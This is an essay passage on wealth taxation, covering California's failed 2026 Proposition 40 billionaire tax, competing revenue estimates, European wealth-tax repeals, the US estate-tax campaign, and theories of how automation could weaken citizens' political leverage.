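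The bargain also has a free-rider problem. Every billionaire would benefit if the others supported a good tax, but one billionaire's support hardly changes the chance of getting it, so each has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. Neither side can easily guarantee the deal either, since a later government could raise the rate and the billionaires could still lobby for repeal.

Amodei also says that wealthy people have an obligation to help, and notes that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Bill Gates, who is giving away nearly all of his, argues that such gifts cannot replace taxes. Pringle reports that Gates said in a November 2026 interview that governments will always have the main responsibility for inequality and that a world with AI will need "the ability to tax billionaires." The size of his own planned gift supports his argument, since about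 $100 billion over 20 years averages $5 billion a year, about 1% of what Saez and Zucman estimate Warren's wealth tax would raise in its first year.

Jeff Bezos told CNBC in May 2026 that doubling his taxes would do nothing for a teacher in Queens, and proposed instead that the bottom half of earners pay no federal income tax, according to Axios. He is nearly right about his own taxes, since a 5% tax on his $218 billion would raise about $11 billion, or $32 for each American. But Saez and Zucman estimate that the same tax on all 938 American billionaires would raise about $1,100 for each American, or about $3,300 for a teacher with two children.

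## California's billionaire tax vote of 2026

On 3 November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a proposed one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of the state's billionaires. A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored it to replace federal money that Congress had cut from Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes. No American state had ever taxed billionaires on their net worth. The measure lost. Before the vote, economists on both sides had estimated how much it would raise and who would escape it, so the case bears on the premises about collection and cost as well as the one about voters.

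### How the tax would have worked

The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* would have taxed people who lived in California on 1 January 2026 on their wealth as of 31 December 2026. Someone who moved to Texas in March would still have owed 5% of everything they owned in December. The final text appeared on 26 November 2025, so billionaires had about five weeks to leave before the residency date.

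The short notice was deliberate. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) cites a study finding that state estate taxes, at an average rate of 8.25%, reduce the number of billionaires who die in a state by 35%. By extrapolation, a 5% levy announced long in advance could drive away about 21% of the tax base. Saez gave the measure's drafters unpaid advice on its design and revenue estimate.

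The rate would have risen in small steps from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. Someone with $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5%, or about $26 million, and someone with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million. The gradual increase avoided the sudden jump in the Sanders–Khanna bill. But between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, each extra $1 million of wealth would have added $500,000 to $600,000 to the tax owed, so owners would have had a strong reason to argue for a low valuation.

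Taxpayers could have paid in 2027 or in five annual instalments, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance. The tax on a $10 billion fortune would have been $500 million, and instalments would have added about $75 million. An owner whose shares were rising 20% a year would still have gained by paying in instalments.

The tax excluded most pensions and real estate that people owned directly, which is already subject to property tax. Large gifts after 15 October 2025 would still have counted as the giver's wealth, and debts to relatives would not have reduced it.

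The state would have valued a private company at its book value plus 7.5 times its average annual profit over three years. A company with a book value of $200 million and an average profit of $100 million would have been valued at $950 million. Because this formula undervalues young AI companies, the measure also barred valuations below the price in any funding round of the previous two years, unless the owner had clear evidence that the price was much too high. Such prices can change fast. Boll and colleagues note that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The tax on a 1% stake would have been $190 million at the first valuation and about $480 million at the second.

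Company owners could have deferred the tax if it exceeded the value of all their publicly traded assets. They would then have paid 5% of whatever they later took out of the company, even after leaving California, and nothing if the company failed.

Another rule would have presumed that a founder's share of a private company was at least as large as her share of the votes. If she owned 20% of a $10 billion company but held 60% of the votes, she would have owed $300 million instead of $100 million, unless she could prove with an appraisal that her stake was worth less. The rule did not cover publicly traded shares, which the state would have taxed at their market price.

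Health care would have received 90% of the revenue, and education and food aid the rest. The measure's text put the federal cuts to Medi-Cal at about $190 billion over ten years. The health care share would have covered nearly half of that if the tax had raised $100 billion, or about a seventh if it had raised $30 billion.

### Why the revenue estimates differ

California's billionaires had a combined $843 billion in late 2022 and about $2.06 trillion three years later. Boll and colleagues attribute this 144% rise mainly to the AI boom. By July 2026, 250 billionaires had $2.3 trillion. A 5% tax on that would be $115 billion, or $104 billion after the 10% that the July revision of their paper subtracts for avoidance and evasion. About two thirds of the wealth was in large holdings of listed shares, which owners must report to the federal securities regulator, so most of it would have been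 easy to find and value.

Joshua Rauh, an economist at the Hoover Institution, and his co-authors expected the tax to raise only about $30 billion. They also calculated that the state would lose $38.9 billion overall, because departing billionaires would stop paying income tax. An earlier version of their paper put the revenue at $40 billion and the net loss at $24.7 billion.

| | Boll, Saez and Zucman | Rauh and co-authors |
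|---|---|---|
| Tax base lost to departures | 5% in the main estimate | Nearly 30%, from publicly confirmed departures |
| Risk that courts strike down the tax | Not counted | Reduces expected revenue |
| State income tax that billionaires pay | $3.2 billion a year | $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion a year |
| How long the state loses income tax | Temporarily | Permanently |
| Revenue from the levy | $104 billion | About $30 billion |

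Much of the disagreement about departures concerns Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google. They own almost a quarter of all Californian billionaire wealth, so the state would have lost about $25 billion if both had left in time. California does not accept that someone has moved just because they bought a house elsewhere. Page has reportedly spent most of his time in Florida since late December 2025, and Boll and colleagues accept that he might have won his case. Brin's case looked weaker because he reportedly divided his time between Nevada and California and still worked at Google's parent company in Silicon Valley. If Page and three smaller billionaires had left in time, the estimate would fall to $89 billion.

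Departures alone cannot explain a figure as low as $30 billion. Supporters had started from total wealth of $2.19 trillion, and even with 30% of that removed, a 5% tax would raise about $77 billion. Rauh and co-authors also reduced their estimate to reflect the risk that a court would strike down the tax. If that risk accounts for the whole remaining gap, they gave the tax about a 40% chance of surviving. Their $30 billion is therefore partly an average of two outcomes, a large sum if the tax survived and nothing if it didn't. Boll and colleagues estimate what the state would have collected if it had won in court, and a government deciding how much to spend would need both figures.

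Boll and colleagues may also have missed some taxpayers. Among the very rich, the average wealth of people above any threshold is usually a fixed multiple of that threshold, a pattern known as a Pareto distribution. Californians with more than $4.5 billion own about 4.5 times that threshold on average, but those on the Forbes list with more than $1 billion average almost nine times theirs. This suggests that Forbes has missed many people with fortunes just above $1 billion. Boll and colleagues estimate that there are 368 of them, and that taxing them would add $24 billion even if they evaded a fifth of the tax. But the state would have had to find them first, and it would have had no published estimates of their wealth to check their returns against.

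### How long the income tax losses would last

The estimated net loss of $38.9 billion depends mostly on the assumption that the state never recovers the lost income tax. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, a summary of the first version of Rauh's paper, describes the calculation, which divides the annual loss by the discount rate minus the growth rate. According to Boll and colleagues, this net rate is 1.5%, so each dollar of annual loss counts as about $67. A net loss of $38.9 billion after $30 billion in revenue therefore implies that California would lose roughly $1 billion in income tax every year forever.

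In *Proposition 40* (2026), California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise "tens of billions of dollars" over several years and the income tax loss to be less than $1 billion a year. The table uses a loss of $1 billion a year, discounted at 1.5%.

| How long the loss lasts | Net effect if the levy raises $30 billion | Net effect if it raises $104 billion |
|---|---|---|
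| 5 years | Gain of $25 billion | Gain of $99 billion |
| 20 years | Gain of $13 billion | Gain of $87 billion |
| Forever | Loss of $37 billion | Gain of $37 billion |

Even with revenue of only $30 billion, the state would have come out ahead unless the losses lasted for more than about 40 years.

Boll and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for billionaires to leave permanently over a one-off tax. Anyone who left after 1 January 2026 would still have owed the levy, so the only tax reason to leave was fear of another one. If no second levy came, those who had left would return or new billionaires would replace them. Rauh and co-authors can partly answer this, because Boll and colleagues accept that passing the measure would have made further wealth taxes likely. But if billionaires stayed away because California kept taxing wealth, the calculation should also include the revenue from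 those later taxes.

The annual loss might also have been well below $1 billion, because the richest people pay so little income tax relative to their wealth. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin sold no shares and the company paid no dividends, so the only California income tax they paid on their Google wealth was the 13 cents due on a $1 salary. From 2019 to 2025, Page paid an average of $76 million a year on this wealth, and Brin paid $52 million. Boll and colleagues estimate that the state would lose about $510 million a year if all seven billionaires whom Forbes listed in April as possible leavers moved away permanently.

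Since the tax failed, California may lose some of this money without having collected the levy. If Page and Brin still live outside the state in a few years, with no new wealth tax expected, Rauh's assumption of permanent departures will look more plausible.

### Effects on fortunes and investment

Under either estimate, the tax would have done little to reduce the concentration of wealth. Californian billionaires' wealth grew by 12% in the first half of 2026, more than twice what the tax would have taken. A permanent tax could do more, but Boll and colleagues calculate that its revenue would peak at a rate of about 3.8% a year, after allowing for people leaving and for the tax shrinking old fortunes. They conclude that a state would struggle to run a tax heavy enough to make wealth much less concentrated, and that the federal government would be better placed because Americans owe federal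 tax wherever they live.

Fear of the tax did not cause a visible fall in investment. California's share of all equity investment in American startups averaged 47.7% from 2006 to 2024, then rose to 60.3% in 2025 and 81.6% in the first half of 2026. A few AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, account for most of the rise, so investment in smaller companies could have fallen without showing up in these figures. The figures also do not show what investors would have done if the tax had passed.

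### The campaign and the competing measures

The main opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, and opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. Brin gave $102 million, according to *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax* (Wallace, 2026). *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (Turlock Journal, 2026) puts total spending on that year's 14 propositions at nearly $1 billion, a record for state ballot measures.

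If Brin owned half of his and Page's combined fortune, and the state still counted him as a resident, he would have owed about $14 billion. Contributing $102 million was therefore financially rational if it reduced the chance of owing that much by even one percentage point. No individual supporter of the tax had nearly as much to gain.

Democrats disagreed about the tax. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna campaigned for it, while Governor Gavin Newsom warned that it would drive out the state's richest residents. Newsweek reports that Newsom called instead for a federal minimum tax on people with more than $100 million. Mark Zuckerberg prepared for the tax by negotiating his agreement with Meta.

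Billionaires also paid to put two competing measures, Propositions 41 and 42, on the same ballot. Proposition 42 would ban most retroactive taxes, as well as new state taxes on personal property, which includes shares, business interests and intellectual property. According to the California Attorney General's *Official Title and Summary*, Proposition 42 would also void any conflicting measure on the ballot that received fewer votes. Proposition 40 therefore needed a majority and more "yes" votes than either rival.

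The campaign for Proposition 42 hardly mentioned billionaires. Unions representing firefighters and police officers presented it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, although billionaires gave the campaign $159 million, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Newsom endorsed it too. Proposition 40 would have exempted ordinary retirement savings and counted a billionaire's Roth accounts (a type of tax-free retirement account) only above $10 million.

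### The result

On 9 November, the Associated Press declared Proposition 40 defeated. In that day's count, 5,789,026 people (52.9%) had voted against it and 5,159,356 (47.1%) for it. Most voters in San Francisco and Los Angeles counties supported the tax, while most in Santa Clara County, the centre of Silicon Valley, opposed it.

Proposition 41 also failed, but Proposition 42 passed. The Associated Press called its passage on 13 November, when it had just over 51% of the vote with about 96% of ballots counted, according to the Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. The California Secretary of State's *Election Results* gives 11 December as the deadline for posting certified results for both measures.

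Proposition 42, the competing measure, could have blocked the tax even if a majority had voted for it. In the count of 9 November, Proposition 42 had 5,612,642 "yes" votes. If about 315,000 people had switched sides on Proposition 40, the tax would have had a bare majority but fewer votes than Proposition 42, which would have voided it. With the vote on Proposition 42 unchanged, the tax needed about 51.3% of the vote to take effect.

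### What the defeat can show

The defeat of Proposition 40 is poor evidence that Californians oppose taxing the rich. At the same election they approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). Proposition 3 proposed to make an existing tax on high incomes permanent and spend the money on schools and health care, much like Proposition 40. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, places the defeat in a long Californian record of rejecting or limiting taxes, but the vote for the income tax does not fit that record. Voters may have been more comfortable with a tax they already knew, or less worried that it would make people leave.

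The effect of the money is harder to judge. The tax would have won a majority if 2.9% of voters had switched sides, and a campaign with ten times the funds might have prevented a switch of that size. But the same committee also spent heavily on Proposition 41 and lost, and Proposition 42 fell from 54% in early counts to just over 51%. Money seems to have been more useful for stopping a new tax than for winning approval of something else, though stopping a tax is enough for people who want to keep things as they are.

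The polls are also consistent with several explanations. In October, a UC Berkeley poll found 45% of registered voters in favour, 43% against and 12% undecided. If everyone with an opinion voted as they said they would, about five in six undecided voters would have had to vote no to produce the final result. They could have turned against the tax because of the advertising, or because doubts about a complicated new tax usually grow as a vote approaches, as they did in Switzerland.

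Many Democratic leaders wanted the wealthy to pay more but objected to the way Proposition 40 was written, according to Yu and colleagues. The rule on voting rights in private companies gave founders a specific reason to object. Other objections were weaker. The Hoover Institution's *The Billionaire Wealth Tax* argues that the measure would have removed a constitutional limit on taxing assets such as shares and made future wealth taxes easier. But Proposition 40 set aside older limits "for the purpose of imposing the one-time tax", so a second wealth tax would probably have needed another amendment.

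Even so, the defeat counts against the sixth premise. A majority voted no even though almost none of the voters would have paid the tax, the money would have gone mostly to health care, and voters were willing to tax high incomes. The campaign against the tax also wrote a ban on such taxes into the state constitution, which left supporters worse off than if they had never tried. Democrats who wanted a better-designed tax on assets can no longer pass one through the legislature alone.

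The ban is less of an obstacle to another ballot measure. Proposition 40 was a constitutional amendment, and a new one could override Proposition 42 with a simple majority. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that the sponsoring union plans to try again in 2028, and *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes supporters calling the billionaires' win a "temporary victory". But the next measure would have to override the ban on retroactive taxes as well, or give billionaires time to leave before it applied. With two years' warning, fewer of them would be surprised by a residence date set a few weeks after the text appears.

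## Why wealth taxes have been repealed or kept

Several European countries had a wealth tax for decades and then repealed it, so their experience is better evidence of whether such a tax lasts than that of California, where voters rejected one before it took effect.

### The European record

The OECD counted 12 member countries with an annual wealth tax in 1990 and four in 2017. Austria repealed its tax in 1994, Denmark and Germany in 1997, the Netherlands in 2001, Finland, Iceland and Luxembourg in 2006, and Sweden in 2007. France replaced its tax with a narrower one in 2018. That left Norway, Spain and Switzerland, the three that Economics Observatory lists for 2020. Colombia, which joined the OECD that year, also has a wealth tax.

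In the 36 years since 1990, governments have repealed nine of the 12 wealth taxes then in force. If each tax faced the same chance of repeal every year, that chance was about 3.8%, and a new tax with the same annual risk would have a 46% chance of lasting 20 years. These estimates are rough, because governments copy each other and eight of the nine repeals came between 1994 and 2007.

Some countries have brought back wealth taxes after repealing them. Spain effectively repealed its tax in 2008 by giving every taxpayer a 100% credit, restored it in 2011 as a temporary measure and has kept it since. Iceland revived its tax in 2010, after its banks collapsed, and let it lapse in 2014.

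Governments that repealed wealth taxes usually blamed capital flight, avoidance, and administrative costs that were high relative to the revenue raised. Economics Observatory finds limited evidence for the economic harm they cited, and puts more weight on bad design and a change in political ideas. OECD figures on other taxes are consistent with such a change in ideas. The average top income tax rate in OECD countries fell from 65.7% in 1981 to 41.4% in 2008, and the average corporate tax rate fell from 47% in 1981 to 24% in 2017. Governments cut these rates but kept the taxes because they needed the revenue, while most wealth taxes raised so little that governments could abolish them.

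| | Sweden, 2006 | France, 2017 | Switzerland | Norway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.5% | 0.5% to 1.5% | Up to about 1%, depending on the canton | 1% to 1.1% |
| Threshold for a single person | 1.5 million kronor (about $200,000) | €1.3 million | Usually below 250,000 francs | 1.9 million kroner (about $190,000) |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 0.16% | About 0.2% (2016) | 1.0% (2016) | About 0.4% (2016) |
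| A founder's own company | Mostly exempt | Mostly exempt | Taxed | Taxed, at a low valuation |
| Outcome | Repealed | Cut back to real estate | Kept | Kept |

In this small group, the countries that taxed founders' companies kept their wealth taxes, except Denmark, which taxed business assets in full and repealed its tax.

### Sweden

Sweden taxed wealth from 1911 to 2006. In *The Rise and Fall of Swedish Wealth Taxation*, Henrekson and Du Rietz (2014) calculate what people with different amounts of wealth paid in each of those years. The tax was low until 1934, then rose in steps to a peak in the 1970s and early 1980s.

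Because of other taxes, Sweden's wealth tax cost business owners much more than its rate suggests. An owner who needed cash for the wealth tax usually took a dividend, and from 1977 to 1981 the top tax rate on dividends was 85%. At that rate, an owner needed a dividend of 6.67 kronor to pay each krona of wealth tax, and the company had already paid corporate tax on the profit. For the owner of a large family firm who paid this way, the full cost was mostly between 4% and 6% of the firm's equity a year, unless a rule for people with low incomes reduced it.

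Parliament responded by counting private companies at 30% of their book value from 1978 and exempting them completely in 1991. In 1997 it also exempted controlling owners of listed companies, defined as those with at least 25% of the votes. An owner with 10 billion kronor of shares in a listed company she controlled then owed nothing on them, while a single person with a mortgage-free house worth 4 million kronor owed 22,500 kronor a year.

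Swedish commentators came to describe Sweden's wealth tax as largely "voluntary" for the very rich, while people with moderate wealth found it harder to escape. From 2001 to 2006, household wealth grew by roughly 60%, but revenue from the tax fell from 8.4 billion to 4.8 billion kronor. Henrekson and Du Rietz treat this as strong evidence of growing avoidance, but a lower effective rate also explains part of the fall. By their figures, the rate on a fortune of 2.6 million kronor dropped from 0.4% or 0.5% to less than 0.3% in 2005.

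The Swedish government also gave the outflow of money to other countries as a major reason for repealing its wealth tax. The tax authority reported in the early 2000s that Swedes might have hidden more than 500 billion kronor abroad. A 1.5% tax on that sum would have raised 7.5 billion kronor a year, more than the entire wealth tax was raising by the time it was repealed.

A centre-right government in Sweden voted to end the wealth tax from 1995, but the Social Democrats won the 1994 election and cancelled the repeal before it took effect. In 2002 an official commission told the government to tax all important assets at a much lower rate or to abolish the tax. Nobody in power argued for the broader tax, and a centre-right coalition abolished the existing one soon after winning the 2006 election. The Social Democrats held office again from 2014 to 2022 but did not revive it. By then it had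 few defenders, since it had spared the largest owners and charged people who did not think of themselves as rich.

### France

France's Socialist government introduced a wealth tax in 1982, with rates from 0.5% to 1.5% on wealth above 3 million francs. The right abolished it after winning the 1986 parliamentary election, and the Socialists brought it back in 1989.

The revived tax exempted business assets if the owner ran the company and held at least 25% of it. From 2013 the law also capped income tax and wealth tax together at 75% of a person's income. Without the cap, someone with €1 billion of taxable wealth would have owed about €15 million in wealth tax. If she reported an income of only €2 million, the cap limited her combined bill to €1.5 million. She could keep her reported income low by leaving dividends in a holding company. In 2017 about 358,000 households paid the tax, which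 raised about €4.2 billion.

President Emmanuel Macron replaced France's wealth tax in 2018 with a tax on real estate alone, at the same rates and threshold, and introduced a flat 30% tax on most capital income. An evaluation committee at France Stratégie, a government research body, followed the results for several years. Fewer wealthy taxpayers left France after the reform and more came back, though only a few hundred people a year were involved. Dividends paid to households rose by about 60% in 2018, mostly because of the flat tax. The committee could not find an effect on companies' investment. This is some evidence against the argument that the old tax held back French business, but the tax had exempted most owner-managers, so removing it was unlikely to change their investment much.

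Zucman's 2% minimum tax had no exemption for business assets, so it would have reached the owners whom the old tax missed. He expected it to raise about €20 billion a year from some 1,800 households, nearly five times as much as the old tax had raised from 200 times as many households. The National Assembly passed it in February 2025 by 116 votes to 39, with most members absent, and the Senate rejected it in June. Bernard Arnault, France's richest man, called Zucman a "far-left activist" that September, according to Prospect. The proposal returned in October as part of the budget, and the Assembly defeated it by 228 to 172, with most members voting. The left still wants higher taxes on the wealthy, and France elects a new president in 2027.

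### Switzerland and Norway

Swiss federal law requires every canton to tax wealth but lets each set its own rate. The tax starts at modest levels of wealth and covers most assets, including private companies. The OECD also notes that Switzerland has many wealthy residents. The tax raised 3.7% of all Swiss tax revenue in 2016, and a canton that abolished it would have to raise other taxes noticeably or cut services.

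Other Swiss taxes on capital are light. Private investors generally pay no tax on gains from shares, and nearly all cantons exempt inheritances by children. For a fortune that rises 6% a year, Zurich's effective rate of 0.7% takes about 12% of the gain, and the owner cannot postpone the tax by holding on to the assets. The wealth tax therefore largely substitutes for a capital gains tax, which may be why rich residents tolerate it. Swiss voters have been less willing to add new taxes on the rich, and overwhelmingly rejected a 50% inheritance tax in 2025.

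Norway has had no inheritance tax since abolishing it in 2014. Rådgivende utvalg for finanspolitiske analyser, an official panel of economists, concluded in *Uttalelse 2026* (2026) that the country's combined taxes on wealth, inheritance and property are relatively low. Conservative-led governments cut the wealth tax rate from 1.1% to 0.85% between 2013 and 2021 but kept the tax, and a Labour-led government then raised the rate again.

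Norway's wealth tax dominated the election of September 2025. Business owners campaigned against it, and several had already moved to Switzerland. Labour and its allies still won 88 of the 169 seats in parliament. The Progress Party, which wants to abolish the tax, came second with about 24% of the vote. For 2026 the government kept the rates unchanged and raised the threshold from 1.76 million to 1.9 million kroner (The Local, *Cheaper transport and dental care*, 2025).

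Labour also looked for a settlement that would survive a change of government. In June 2026, the tax commission it had appointed the previous December recommended a rate between 0.25% and 0.75%, according to The Local's *How your taxes could change under Norway's biggest tax reform in decades* (2026). The commission also proposed ending the discounts on shares and business assets and valuing homes closer to market prices. Shares now count at 80% of their assessed value. Without that discount, the tax on them would fall by 15% at a rate of 0.75% and by 72% at a rate of 0.25%. Owners of expensive homes could pay more. The tax on a home worth 12 million kroner would be between 12,500 and 90,000 kroner a year, depending on the rate and how much of the home's value the law exempted.

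The commission's chair, the former Labour politician Eigil Knutsen, argues that stable rules may redistribute more over time than rules that change with each majority (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Knutsen håper Ap inngår skatteforlik med høyresiden*). A permanent tax of 0.75% would cost a shareholder as much as the present tax would if it were in force 85% of the time. For a permanent tax of 0.25%, the equivalent is only 28% of the time. Knutsen's argument is therefore plausible at the top of the range, if the present tax really is in danger, but weak at the bottom.

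No settlement has followed so far. The commission's report contained at least a dozen dissents, mostly about the wealth tax, and the Red party's member resigned (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik vil skattekommisjonen endre skattene*). The Conservatives and the Progress Party still want to abolish the wealth tax, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp åpner for skatteforlik, men krever store skattekutt*. In November 2026 Labour agreed the 2027 budget with three parties of the centre and left. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists no cut in the wealth tax among the changes, which include cheaper diesel and dental care and the halving of a planned cut in social security contributions. The Conservatives took this as a bad sign for a wider deal. The government plans to present its own reform in 2027.

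The surviving taxes have mostly been mild. Even in Spain, where the top rate is 3.5%, a cap linked to income can cut a wealth tax bill by up to 80%, which would leave an effective rate of 0.7%. No country has kept a tax for decades that took 3% or more of its largest fortunes every year. The European record is therefore better evidence for the durability of low wealth taxes than for the durability of taxes high enough to restrain large fortunes.

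High revenue might protect an American wealth tax from repeal, as it has protected the Swiss one. Saez and Zucman estimate that Warren's bill would raise about 1.6% of US GDP, a larger share than Switzerland collects. If it raised only a third of that, as the Penn Wharton forecast implies, Congress could repeal the tax more easily.

### The circularity objection

A sceptic can argue that a wealth tax is either impossible or unnecessary, because rich people powerful enough to need restraining can block the tax or have it repealed, and if they can't, their power was not so dangerous.

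Political power comes in degrees and varies with the subject. A donor may easily obtain a favourable clause in a law that few voters have heard of and still lose a national election about taxes. Norwegian business owners lost such an election in 2025. The French right repealed a wealth tax in 1986 and could not stop its return three years later.

Suppose a country without a wealth tax has a chance p of passing one in any year, and a country with one has a chance q of repealing it. In the long run, the tax is in force for a fraction

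p / (p + q)

of the time. If p is 2% and q is 4%, close to the European rate of repeal, that is a third of the time. If growing fortunes halve p and double q, it falls to 11%. If the tax weakens its opponents enough to halve q, it rises to 50%. The sceptic is right only in the extreme case where p is close to zero. But the formula also shows how delay could make the objection come true, because larger fortunes may make the tax both harder to pass and easier to repeal.

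The repeals partly support the objection. In Sweden, governments of both left and right had granted the very rich exemptions years before the tax ended. The rich did not need to buy politicians, because ministers feared that companies or their owners would leave. By the time the tax was repealed in 2007, an owner with a controlling stake had little reason to care, so the power of the rich is more visible in the exemptions than in the repeal.

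### The campaign against the American estate tax

The political scientist Ian Shapiro and the law professor Michael Graetz studied a similar case, the federal estate tax, in *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2005). In the early 1990s the tax was nearly 80 years old, applied to a very small share of deaths and seemed politically safe. In 1992 two Democratic congressmen proposed lowering the exemption from $600,000 to $200,000 to pay for long-term care. The bill did not pass, but it alarmed people who had never expected to owe the tax.

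A few very rich families paid for lobbying and research to repeal the US estate tax, while farmers and small-business owners represented the campaign in public. Chester Thigpen, an elderly Black tree farmer from Mississippi whose grandparents had been slaves, told Congress in 1995 that he wanted to leave his land to his children. Activists called the tax the "death tax", which made it sound as if everyone would pay it. By the end of the decade, polls regularly found large majorities for repeal.

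Congress could have exempted nearly every farm and small business by raising the estate tax threshold. That would have split the repeal campaign, since the smaller owners would have had no further reason to help the richer ones. But the campaigners held together and demanded full repeal. The tax's defenders were slow to organise because they assumed voters would never side with millionaires. Charities, which receive more bequests when the tax is high, mostly stayed quiet.

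To win, this campaign needed sympathetic small owners and a moral argument as well as money. A tax that starts at $1 billion would not apply to small owners such as tree farmers, so its opponents could not bring them before Congress. They would have to argue that the tax might indirectly harm employees, pensioners or public services, as California's campaign did.

The campaign to repeal the American estate tax succeeded only in part. The tax lapsed for one year in 2010, then returned with a much higher exemption. It applied to about 2% of adult deaths in 2000 and now applies to fewer than 0.2%, while its revenue has fallen from about 0.3% of GDP to 0.1%. Many of the richest families still face a 40% rate, though trusts reduce what they pay. The relief went mostly to smaller owners, whereas in Sweden it went first to the largest.

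### Taxation and representation after automation

All these contests took place in countries whose governments needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Several theories of democracy imply that political rights depend on this need, and full automation would remove much of it.

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that rulers share power with people whose wealth they cannot easily seize. Suppose a medieval king could collect 100 pounds from farmers and 100 from merchants. The farmers cannot hide their land, so they pay whether or not he listens to them. If he ignores the merchants, they hide or ship away half their goods, and he collects only 50 pounds from them. He gains up to 50 pounds by giving the merchants a say in policy, while giving the farmers a say would gain him nothing.

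In the model, taxpayers gain a voice because they can withhold payment, although people often summarise the theory as a bargain of taxes for representation. Most US federal revenue now comes from taxes on labour. If it came instead from the owners of machines, and they could move abroad, the government would have to bargain mainly with them. A wealth tax meant to limit their power would then give them another source of it.

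Oil money can free a government from needing either group. Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, partly because oil money let rulers keep taxes low and spend freely on patronage and security. In a 2004 study, he found that governments became more democratic when taxes were high relative to the services people received, but not when taxes were high relative to income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that resource wealth did not generally make them less democratic, so the effect of oil remains in dispute.

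Norway is an encouraging exception. It found large oil fields in 1969, long after it had become a democracy, and its citizens kept control of the money. But the Norwegian state still needs its people to work and pay income tax, so its experience is not evidence of what would happen if the state did not need them.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on the threat of revolt. In their account, elites extended the vote when large numbers of people could organise against them, because a promise of redistribution alone was not credible when elites could break it once the crowds went home. Trammell and Patel connect this to industrialisation, which brought workers that owners depended on into places where they could organise. Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2021 essay that democracy could therefore prove temporary, because automation could take away the force of strikes and let governments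 replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution should become easier "as long as democracy lasts". A government would no longer need to let people keep large rewards for hard work. People also see inherited capital as a less just source of inequality than earnings, so the state could equalise it with less risk of setting a precedent against personal rights in general.

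On whether it would stay in charge, they suggest that power can also come from the ability to destroy. Technology may let many more people cause great damage, for example with engineered viruses, and a society might find a safer way to keep that kind of power widely shared. They compare this to exercise, which people once got from work and now have to make a point of getting.

This is the weakest part of Trammell and Patel's case. A commenter on their essay, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people could lose influence to AI, objects that biological weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state run by machines. If the threat did work, a government would have a strong reason to watch or confine its population. The commenter also points out that states now depend on people as officials, police and soldiers as well as workers, and that automation could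 reduce their dependence on people in all these roles at about the same time.

If machines made human labour worthless, elections and courts would still exist at first. Officials might keep obeying election results and court rulings from habit or conviction, as constitutional monarchs obey parliaments that no longer have to threaten them. But a wealth tax would then depend on the continued restraint of whoever controlled the machines.

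### Acting early and writing the tax into a constitution

If citizens' leverage is going to decline, they have a reason to pass the tax before it does. A government that starts now would also build the registers and valuation methods that a heavier tax would need later.

A wealth tax adopted early can still be repealed. Sweden's took effect in 1911 and lasted 96 years, but it still gained exemptions. A wealth tax would also need support that lasts through the transition. If its revenue bought shares for every citizen, many voters would have property of their own to defend, whereas an annual payment would give them only a claim on the next budget.

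A constitution could make repeal harder, but most constitutional tax clauses only permit or limit a tax and don't require anyone to collect it. Germany's constitution still lists the wealth tax as a source of revenue for its states. In 1995 the constitutional court ruled that the wealth tax law treated owners unequally because it used outdated values for real estate and current values for other assets. Parliament let the tax lapse instead of correcting the values. In California, opponents of a wealth tax used the constitution against it through Proposition 42.

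A clause requiring a wealth tax would also need to fix the rate, because Swiss cantons must charge one but several have cut their rates to attract rich residents. It would have to cover valuation and exemptions too, or a hostile legislature could use them to make the tax ineffective, as Sweden's did. Even then, the legislature could leave the tax authority short of staff.

A constitutional tax rate set for slow-growing fortunes would be too low to restrain them if automation made them grow much faster. The break-even rate is 0.9% for a fortune that grows by 6% a year, but 19% for one that grows by 30%. A constitution could instead tie the rate to the measured growth of the largest fortunes, though their owners would then have a strong incentive to influence who measured it.
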